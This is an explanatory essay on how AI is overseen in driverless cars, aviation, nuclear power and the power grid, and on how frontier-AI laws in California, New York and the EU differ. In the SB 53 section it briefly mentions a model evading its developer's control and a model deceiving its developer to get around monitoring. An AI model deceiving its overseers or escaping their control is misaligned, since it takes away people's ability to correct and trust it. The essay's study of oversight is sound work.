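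Waymo says none of the eleven closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. This is weak evidence that the behaviour is harmless, because if one in five such incidents injured somebody, there would still be about a 9 percent chance of no injuries in eleven incidents.

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still have a dangerous fault on freeways. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), California changed Waymo's permit to restrict freeway driving but left rides on surface streets alone. The department will review the ban when Waymo can show that its cars detect and properly respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Banning every Waymo ride would have sent passengers back to human drivers on the streets where Waymo's cars crash less, while doing nothing because the average safety record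 was good would have left road workers exposed to a fault that one recall had not fixed.

If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, the ban will still lead to some injuries that would otherwise have been avoided, though probably few, since Waymo drives so little there. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, thinks autonomous vehicles should meet a higher standard than people before they become widespread. Adkins's complaint is a good argument against excluding a fleet that is safer overall, but a weak one for tolerating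 the same error repeatedly.

Regulators need a better test of whether a recall has worked. Waymo installed an update to correct how its cars behaved around closed lanes, but the behaviour continued. The same apparently happened with school buses. A regulator should close a recall when there is evidence that the behaviour has stopped, which may be long after the last car receives the new software.

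### Whether existing regulators are enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept oversight of dangerous uses but doubt that AI calls for anything new. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. They expect it to spread slowly in highly consequential uses, where safety concerns already hold it back. Regulators often enforce that caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely expand road testing faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also take seriously the concern that existing rules for high-risk AI are too burdensome.

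Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues against drastic new controls on AI, but it is compatible with the ordinary-harm argument. They write that when people begin using AI in new ways that can do serious damage, "we can and must regulate them". Their example is the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. Automated trading probably played a part in the crash, which led to new curbs such as circuit breakers. If an aviation authority already checks landing systems well, the ordinary-harm argument gives no reason to create a second authority.

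Existing limits are less dependable than the essay suggests, as one of its own examples shows. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in many cases meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. The model looked accurate in internal tests, and hospitals used it on patients despite general caution about complex models. It then missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

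A technology that develops slowly can still spread quickly. CBS News listed five cities where Waymo offered driverless rides in November 2025. A year later, according to Potter, it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas. An existing regulator is therefore adequate only if its data, staff and powers keep up with the technology's use. In the United States, the data on driverless cars do not keep up as long as most companies can withhold their mileage.

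### Checks matched to the use

Oversight is justified because people are exposed to systems that might fail, so the checks should vary with that exposure. A network that finds runways in archive photographs needs no certificate, but the same network needs the strictest scrutiny when it lands a full airliner by itself. A warehouse robot that can cause only bruises may need nothing beyond ordinary workplace rules.

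Laboratory research usually puts nobody outside the laboratory at risk. A team that trains a neural network to recognise runways in stored images endangers no passengers or neighbours. The case for oversight applies as soon as the team tests its work over houses or on a public road, as Uber did in Tempe, even if the company calls the testing research.

The argument therefore does not support licensing all AI research, capping computing power or pausing the training of larger models. Anyone who wants those measures has to show that development itself endangers outsiders, for example because a model could escape its developers' control or help people build weapons. That may well be true, but failures in deployed systems, such as a taxi driving between traffic cones, are not evidence for it.

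## How AI in aviation and power plants is overseen now

In late 2026, most AI in aviation and nuclear power advises people or searches their documents, and very little of it directly controls equipment such as rudders or valves. Regulators in both sectors have long had strict rules for equipment that can directly cause an accident. They are still deciding what to require of software that only makes suggestions, and of machine-learning components that may one day do more than that.

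Airbus signed an agreement with the French company Mistral AI in May 2026, and one of its specialists later said it expected the first applications to be in documentation and pilot assistance (Aviation Week, *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*). At an EASA conference in September, the finalists in a competition for aviation AI included a cockpit system that organises information and compares options for the crew. Its maker says the pilot remains the decision-maker, AVweb reports. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, expects near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic".

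Nuclear plants also use AI mainly for records and paperwork. The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* reports that ThermalLimits.ai, an application closer to the reactor, won an innovation award from the International Atomic Energy Agency. It forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits, which restrict how hard operators may run it. People still operate the reactor, but a forecast that overstates the margin could lead them to plan on running it closer to those limits than they realize.

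### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI by how much authority people give it. Its concept paper of March 2024 divides the upper three levels in two:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Make every decision, without using the AI directly |
| 1A | Improves what a person can perceive or know | Decide and act |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Decide and act |
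| 2A | Acts automatically to help a person reach a goal | Oversee it and can override it at any time |
| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal | Oversee it and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Monitor it remotely and can step in |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Nothing during the operation |

The same network can be at different levels depending on how it is used. A runway network that only draws a guidance line on the pilot's screen is at Level 1. If the autopilot follows the line while the pilot watches, the system is at Level 2. If the autopilot lands the aircraft with nobody supervising, the system is at Level 3.

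These levels describe the AI's authority. To classify danger, EASA relies on the assurance levels that aviation already uses, which run from A for the most critical functions down to D for much less critical ones. In the 2024 paper, EASA says that it will at first accept components trained on labelled examples only if none of their parts needs level A or B, and components trained on unlabelled data only at level D. It explains that operating experience is limited and that there are not yet accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives.

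Under this restriction, a developer could apply for approval of a runway network that advises a watching pilot, which Balduzzi and colleagues put at level C. EASA would reject the fully autonomous version, which they put at level A, so the network in the invented crash would not have reached an airliner under the 2024 guidance.

The restriction is sensible, but it works only if systems are graded correctly. If pilots follow the guidance line without checking it, the system is more dangerous than its level C grade indicates, just as MCAS on the 737 MAX was more dangerous than its own grade indicated. EASA now warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advises authorities to ask whether people can realistically perform their role in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

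### Learning assurance

Nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour back to written requirements, so EASA proposes "learning assurance", in which developers carry out planned work to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must also show that the component performs well on new data and tolerates variation in its inputs.

For a network that detects runways in camera images, the work would go roughly as follows. The developers first write down the operational domain, meaning the airports, weather, light and approach angles in which the aircraft will use the system. From this they derive a more detailed domain for the network, which might include camera glare and the runway's width in pixels. They then collect and label images that represent the whole domain, train the network on some of them and test it on the rest. They convert the network to run on the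 aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. Once it is in service, the operator monitors it for conditions that differ from the training data.

Engineers draw the traditional development process as a V, with requirements down one side and checks up the other. EASA's W-shaped process adds a second V. A personal blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), explains that one V covers the data and the other the implementation. It adds that EASA treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability. A certifier who cannot tell which rule produced an output can at least check that it came from conditions the developers had prepared for.

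In the invented crash, this process would have required somebody to decide whether wet tarmac at dusk was inside the domain, and then either collect images of those conditions or forbid landings in them. The building site beside the runway is harder to anticipate, because a domain described by rainfall, light and visibility could include that evening even if no training image resembled it.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives developers limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the network. If an operating manual permits landings in "moderate rain", for example, the developer has to decide how many rainy images are enough, from which cameras and at what times of day. Two competent teams could decide differently and both believe they had complied.

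### Proposals, not yet rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers AI-based assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2), according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, which EASA drafted in response to the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026. EASA had yet to respond to them in September, according to AVweb, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

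Developers can seek approval in the meantime. When a design has a novel feature that the ordinary rules don't cover, EASA can write special conditions for that project, and it says in its AI roadmap that it already uses its concept papers this way. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager thought an AI system for detecting other air traffic might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment afterwards. Special conditions let a regulator learn from a real product before it writes general rules, but they also make it harder for outsiders to know what standard the next applicant will have to meet.

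In June 2026 EASA released another concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It adds symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It also covers Level 3. Reinforcement learning is difficult to fit into learning assurance because there is no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect. Developers instead have to show that the simulator and the reward are sound, since a mistake in either can lead the system to learn dangerous behaviour.

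According to mefby, the June paper suggests two ways to oversee a Level 3 system. A person could watch remotely and intervene when the system raises an alert, or a separate "operational oversight system" could monitor it. The remote person can help only if the system detects a problem, and the network in the invented crash had high confidence and raised no alarm. The separate system resembles the guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but the problem would still go unnoticed if both systems misjudged the same wet runway.

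The blog also describes a proposed "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, its developer could receive a one-level reduction in the required assurance, except for the most catastrophic failures. This addresses the fair complaint that certifiers traditionally count the accidents a system might cause and ignore those it might prevent. But data on rare accidents is scarce, which makes it hard to demonstrate this benefit, just as it makes it hard to demonstrate safety. The 2024 paper had ruled out reducing assurance levels for the parts of a learned component.

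The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates learned AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing while in use. Engineers can test a learned network as a fixed version and assess it again after retraining. A network that adapts during flights keeps changing after it is tested, so earlier test results might not apply to it. The roadmap recommends working within existing aviation rules and starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience. It is not binding, but an airliner with an AI component must still meet the ordinary certification rules, including the ban on single failures that could cause a catastrophe.

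### SMART

The FAA both regulates American aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, so it sometimes has to judge the safety of its own tools. One of these is Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, or SMART. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where congestion will develop and recommend changes to routes and schedules. The company Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year, $875 million contract.

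SMART is for traffic managers, who plan the flow of aircraft across the airspace, not for the controllers who keep individual aircraft apart. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, says that the machine "never makes a decision". Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, explains that specialists in Washington analyse the output and send recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to follow them. SMART would probably be Level 1B on EASA's scale.

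The FAA launched SMART, an AI air traffic control tool, on 21 September 2026 at the three main airports around Washington. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union, NATCA, said it could not comment on the tool's effect on its members' work because it had not been involved in the design, testing or implementation. The airlines' trade association welcomed the tool. Don Beyer, whose congressional district includes Reagan National Airport, objected to his constituents being used as "guinea pigs". Graham's *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) reports that by 2 October a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of Beyer's worries.

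On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the rollout of SMART until the agency had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They also asked what standards SMART would have to meet before it went nationwide. On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of the centres that manage traffic between airports. The agency reported that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. In its announcement, the FAA did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

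The expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats asked what performance data had justified it and what safety reviews the FAA had done, and called the failure to inform Congress "unacceptable". According to MeriTalk, Bedford replied at a hearing on 1 December that users of the airspace had asked to try the tool on routes outside the capital region, that SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and control centres, and that controllers keep their authority over the distance between aircraft. Representative Hank Johnson asked for the benchmarks that would show SMART was ready to expand. Bedford mentioned a safety officer embedded in the project and the tool's isolation from controllers' systems, but named no benchmark.

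Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, was not satisfied by the separation argument. He said that if SMART did not change controllers' procedures, aviation unions would be saying so too, but they were telling him the opposite. His point has some force, because software can be separate from a controller's screen and still change the number of aircraft on it. If SMART predicts that a section of airspace will be quiet and managers send flights there, the controller there has to handle them even if the prediction was wrong.

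### What would have justified the expansion

The FAA needed less evidence for the routing tool than it would for a landing system, because several people must accept a poor recommendation before it affects a flight, and controllers and pilots can still correct the result. Delaying the tool would also postpone its benefits, since better routing saves fuel and may keep aircraft away from storms. But the published figures measure efficiency, and a tool that saves ten minutes per flight could still sometimes overload a controller.

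The number of flights is also small. SMART helped to reroute 180 during the 50 days, fewer than four a day. Even if none of them had a safety problem, such as an overloaded controller or a route into worse weather, a tester could be 95 percent confident only that the rate of such problems was below one in 60 (3/180, by the rule of three). American controllers handle more than 40,000 flights a day. If SMART came to reroute 1 percent of them, a rate of one in 60 would mean six or seven problems a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 180 flights are too few to establish that.

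The FAA could have gathered better evidence by running SMART in the background for all 22 centres, recording its recommendations without sending them to anyone, and then comparing its forecasts with what happened. That would have produced thousands of cases at almost no risk, including kinds of weather that the Washington area rarely has in early autumn. Success around three airports is weak evidence of how SMART would perform with snow in Denver or a line of thunderstorms over Florida, which is another case of distribution shift.

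Bedford told the committee about a storm that had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He thought SMART's predictions could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could test this by giving SMART only the data available that morning and seeing what it recommended. Analysts would also need to count the days on which SMART predicted a fast storm that never arrived, because false alarms waste fuel and lead managers to ignore its warnings.

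A record of the recommendations that local managers reject would be just as useful. If they reject one in five and usually turn out to be right, the human check is working but the tool needs improvement. If they reject almost none, either the tool is excellent or the managers have stopped checking. The FAA would have to find out which, perhaps by asking some managers to plan the same traffic without seeing SMART's recommendations.

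The agency should have chosen its thresholds before the trial began, because it is too easy to decide afterwards that the results were good enough. The original validation period would have ended on 20 December, so waiting for it to finish would have delayed the expansion by less than six weeks. A trial also needs a stated result that would end it, even if the expansion can be defended as a larger trial because a national tool eventually needs national data.

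### AI assistants in nuclear plants

In August 2026 Atomic Canyon (2026), a company that makes AI for the nuclear industry, announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, NIVA, was available across the North American nuclear fleet. It developed NIVA with three industry bodies, whose member plants can use it. Staff can ask questions in plain language and receive answers that cite the source records. They can also search reports of past events at other plants by meaning as well as by keyword. A module to guide staff through troubleshooting was still in development, with a pilot planned for later that year.

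None of these functions sends commands to plant equipment. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, sees the purpose as helping a workforce that is short of engineers, not replacing it. NIVA had a six-month pilot before its wider release, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Its makers have a good case that it will help safety, because a technician is more likely to use a report of a similar valve failure if finding it takes two minutes instead of an afternoon.

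Staff can catch invented answers by opening the cited documents, but this won't show them what NIVA missed. If a technician asks whether a type of pump has failed before, the answer could cite five genuine documents and still omit the one relevant report. To measure how often this happens, testers would need questions for which experts had already found every relevant record by hand. Errors would matter more in the planned troubleshooting module, because a wrong suggestion could lead staff to open, close or ignore something they shouldn't.

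### AI-written licensing documents

A company that wants to build a reactor must persuade the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the reactor will be safe, using documents that run to thousands of pages. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes an experiment in which a US Department of Energy team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application. The work took one day instead of the four to six weeks a team of people would normally need. The department's partners included two national laboratories, Microsoft and the NRC itself.

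Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra criticised this use of AI in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute. They argued that generated text can contain subtle errors that are hard to find in long technical documents, and that preparing a safety case is part of making a plant safe. An engineer who has to explain why a cooling pump will start after an earthquake may discover while writing that it won't. If a language model writes a fluent explanation first, the engineer may never look for the flaw. They also objected to loosening nuclear rules to supply AI data centres with power sooner.

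In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Jackson Harter of the Idaho National Laboratory says AI gets a document "between 70 and 90% of the way there" and that an expert must check the result and is responsible for it. Harter spent four years building reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate Natrium, a reactor project in Wyoming. He also says that spending less time on drafting leaves more time to develop and test safety measures. Bill Gates says the company behind Natrium, which he founded, uses AI to check plans and designs as well as to prepare permits.

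The Energy Department's team used AI to recast an existing safety analysis as an application. If engineers did the thinking beforehand, the loss that Khlaaf and Guerra fear is smaller, though the model could still drop a condition or copy a wrong value. Their objection is much stronger when a model writes the analysis. The same newspaper describes a University of Wyoming project that gives AI a safer role. Its language model will move data between established computer models of heat in nuclear fuel and catch common errors, but it will not invent methods or guess at answers.

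Harter's reply about expert review is reasonable, but it needs evidence. The errors in a draft that is 90 percent finished are not marked, so the expert has to check all 208 pages. A laboratory could measure how well this works by planting known mistakes in AI drafts. If reviewers found 45 of 50 planted errors, they would probably miss about two in a draft with 20 real ones. The laboratory could then examine how serious the missed errors tended to be. It should run the same test on drafts by people, who also make mistakes. A time saving of several weeks does not measure either error rate.

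Faster drafting also gives the regulator more to review. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to decide on new reactor licences within 18 months, and in July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page rewrite of its licensing rules (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). If applicants can write more documents in less time while reviewers have a fixed deadline, reviewers may give each page less attention.

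The NRC also uses AI. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* mentions Microsoft's Copilot and an in-house tool called SimplifAI, and says the agency is exploring AI for licensing and inspections. Its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, wants staff to know how to validate an output and when human judgement must prevail. This matters most when an AI-assisted reviewer reads an AI-written application. Language models trained on similar text may overlook the same gap, so a second model is not as independent a check as a second engineer may be.

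### Learned control

Researchers have given AI more direct control than the industry has. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in a simulator, then let it control the magnets of an experimental fusion machine in Lausanne. The network held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which AI agents keep a simulated power grid running by switching connections as demand changes and lines fail. The best agents have kept the grid running in situations where doing nothing would cause a blackout.

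These results show that learned control can work on hard physical problems, but they are weak evidence for using it in a power plant. A fusion experiment runs for seconds at a time with specialists present, and it can't melt down. A simulated blackout harms nobody, so the agents can fail thousands of times while they learn. An agent running a real grid would meet faults that the simulator's designers left out, and its mistakes could cut off power to hospitals.

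The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators have begun to prepare for AI, and in 2024 they published a joint paper on developing it for nuclear uses. They advised developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has, and to design the wider system to stay safe when the AI fails. This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to treat the learned component as untrusted.

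In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several other countries issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. They warned against letting large language models make safety decisions in these systems and advised operators to keep people responsible and to plan for AI failures. The guidance is sound, but it is not a binding outside check. A nuclear plant's existing licence conditions do bind its operator, and for now they do more than any AI guidance to keep machine-learning controllers away from reactors.

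### Harm from advice

A recommendation can hurt people only if somebody acts on it, so the danger depends on both the tool and its users. Suppose a tool gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 recommendations and its users catch 90 percent of these errors. They will follow dangerous advice once in 10,000 recommendations. Now suppose the developer reduces the errors to one in 5,000, but users catch only half of them because they rarely see a mistake any more. The developer can truthfully report that the tool is five times better, even though users still follow dangerous advice once in 10,000 recommendations.

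Extra reviewers may add less protection than expected if they all rely on the same information. If three people each missed one bad recommendation in ten, and did so independently, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. But the FAA's specialists, its command centre and its local managers may all be looking at the same forecast. When the forecast is wrong, they may all accept it, and the chance of a miss could be closer to one in ten. A local manager who looks outside at an approaching storm is a better check than another person reading the same forecast.

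Under EASA's principle for approving such tools, a tool may need no approval of its own if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should qualify to a standard that matches the risk. The need for approval depends on how people use the tool, not on whether it is described as "advisory". By this test, a technician who follows NIVA's answer without reading the records it cites is relying on an unapproved safety tool, while one who reads them all is using it as a search engine.

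Neither the FAA nor the NRC has shown how it would apply such a test. The FAA judged SMART's readiness itself and has not published a threshold. The NRC is still considering where its approach to licensees' AI needs to change, though Carusone says the agency must understand what the AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. An outside body with access to the records could investigate SMART the way the NTSB investigates crashes, and could do so before a crash happens.

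Those records would need to include errors that people caught. If a manager rejects a route that would have sent a dozen flights into a storm, there is no accident to investigate. But a busier manager at another centre might accept the same bad recommendation the following week. A duty to report serious errors in advice, even when nobody followed it, would let regulators see the pattern before it causes harm.

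## How laws on catastrophic AI risk differ from laws on dangerous uses

California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most powerful AI models, would not have applied to the Tempe crash, the San Francisco dragging or either 737 MAX accident, even if it had been in force at the time. Its drafters were concerned with very large harms from a small number of models. The EU's AI Act also has rules for powerful models, but much of it regulates systems of any size according to their use.

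### Why legislators single out very large harms

Regulators learn much of what they know about dangerous machines from accidents. Investigators find the cause, regulators change the rules, and later designs avoid the fault. Suppose a new type of aircraft has ten hidden faults, and engineers discover each one only after it causes a crash that kills 150 people. By the time the aircraft is safe, 1,500 people have died. That is a terrible loss, but a society can survive it and learn from it. If each fault killed a million people instead, even one accident would be too great a loss to accept as a way of learning. People who expect AI accidents of that size therefore have good reason to want checks before the first one.

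Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) accept that they should take precautions even where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and that they should extrapolate from trends in research and adoption. The code also treats a risk as worse if the harm may come faster than anyone can respond, set off other harms, or be impossible to reverse. A company may also have overwritten the records that would explain an incident by the time it learns that the incident happened.

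Ordinary regulation is also partly preventive, since certifiers examine airliners before they carry passengers. Learning from accidents can be too slow in aviation too, as the second 737 MAX crash showed. But certifiers use decades of crash reports to decide which hazards to check for, and nobody has a comparable record of disasters caused by general-purpose AI.

Rare, large accidents can also account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose accidents that kill about 10 people happen 100 times a year, causing 1,000 deaths. If each tenfold increase in size makes accidents 20 times as rare, the next two sizes kill an average of 500 and 250 people a year, so the small accidents cause the most deaths. If each increase makes accidents only five times as rare, those averages are 2,000 and 4,000, and a regulator who looked only at common accidents would miss most of the expected harm.

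Nobody has the records that would show which of these patterns is closer to the truth for AI. The small accidents still kill 1,000 people a year under both patterns, and they may be much cheaper to prevent. The calculation can justify extra attention to very large harms, but it doesn't justify neglecting smaller ones.

Legislatures also have a practical reason to write separate laws. Aircraft, cars and reactors already have regulators with staff and legal powers, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon falls outside those regulators' sectors. A legislature with limited time can reasonably start with the harms that no existing agency covers.

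### SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

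- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

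The law lets companies release models without prior approval, so the state has much less power over a model than a certifier has over an airliner. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their own frameworks and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

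The threshold of 50 people is hard to derive from the argument about learning from accidents. According to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft set it at 100. Aviation has learned from many crashes that killed more people than that. The causes listed in the law explain its purpose better. A model that helps someone release a pathogen might contribute to 51 deaths or to millions, depending on the pathogen, whereas a crash can kill only the people in the aircraft and those near the crash site.

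California also tries to learn from smaller events. Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, including any loss of control of a frontier model that causes even one death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for much the same reason.

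### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its three causes, and California's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

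New York is stricter about reporting. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can add its own reporting requirements. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

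The RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The federal government opposes both states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

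### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of "systemic risk", a risk specific to those models' advanced capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The definition mentions public health and safety but sets no minimum number of deaths. Companies can sign the code of practice as evidence, but not conclusive proof, that they comply.

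Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. They must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure. Possible sources of risk include unreliable performance and a model's access to physical systems.

European officials therefore have more room than Californian officials to address accidental errors by a powerful model under this part of the law, but they must still show that the risk is systemic. Because the code covers models and not complete systems, a company that trains only a small runway-detection network has no duties under it, whatever the network does.

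### The EU's rules for dangerous uses

The AI Act's "high-risk" rules apply to certain regulated products and to a list of uses in Annex III, with no threshold for computing power, revenue or deaths. The list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The road traffic entry covers software that manages traffic, such as traffic-light control, but not software that drives a car. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

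None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private utility that installs a learned grid controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet these duties.

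The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the new definition as narrower, and legislators intended to exclude systems that posed little danger.

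However, they kept the rule that a component is also a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety. The Omnibus applies this even to systems whose stated purpose is only efficiency. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the rule can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. A program that switches power lines to save money would qualify if a wrong switch could cut power to a hospital.

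The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May before the Omnibus became law, take a narrower view of infrastructure. They require a safety component to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting dangerous faults or triggering a safe stop. They classify software that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic as high-risk, but not software that only analyses traffic flow.

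Some of the draft's electricity examples are hard to reconcile. One system it classifies as high-risk detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution and shutdowns. The draft excludes another system that detects such anomalies, because a human operator checks them and the system only "enriches" decisions. Elsewhere, the draft says that human involvement cannot change whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list.

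The draft also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, although it acknowledges that the system's errors could affect grid stability. If a wrong forecast could lead to a blackout that endangers people, this exclusion fits poorly with the Omnibus. Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026. The Commission should use those guidelines to resolve the conflict.

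The draft covers an infrastructure system only if a national government has designated its operator as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that an identical system used by an undesignated operator would be outside these rules. The draft also excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production from this category because other laws govern nuclear safety, though components in the electrical parts of a nuclear plant could be included.

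The EU regulates AI in airliners through aviation law. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, and the Omnibus adds this duty to seven more articles of the EU's aviation regulation. The requirements will therefore affect cockpit systems through rules like those EASA is now preparing. A duty to take the requirements into account is weaker than a duty to apply them, but it lets aviation specialists decide what data quality or human oversight should mean on an aircraft.

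### Two invented accidents

In the invented air crash, a small neural network gets a runway's position wrong and 150 people die. In a second invented case, a learned controller at a private utility is meant to disconnect parts of the grid when it detects a dangerous overload. One winter night it mistakes an unusual but harmless pattern of demand for an overload and cuts power to a region of three million people. Restoring power takes two days, and 60 people die, including patients whose breathing machines stop. Both systems are on sale in California, New York and the EU.

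| Law | Position in December 2026 | Airliner crash, 150 deaths | Regional blackout, 60 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sector rules | In force | Aviation certification and crash investigation apply | Grid reliability rules apply, though they were not written for learned controllers |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Will not apply | Will not apply |
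| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force, with a voluntary code | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| EU AI Act's high-risk rules | Start on 2 December 2027 (stand-alone systems) and 2 August 2028 (products) | Indirectly, through aviation law | Probably from December 2027, if the utility is a designated critical entity and did not install the controller earlier |

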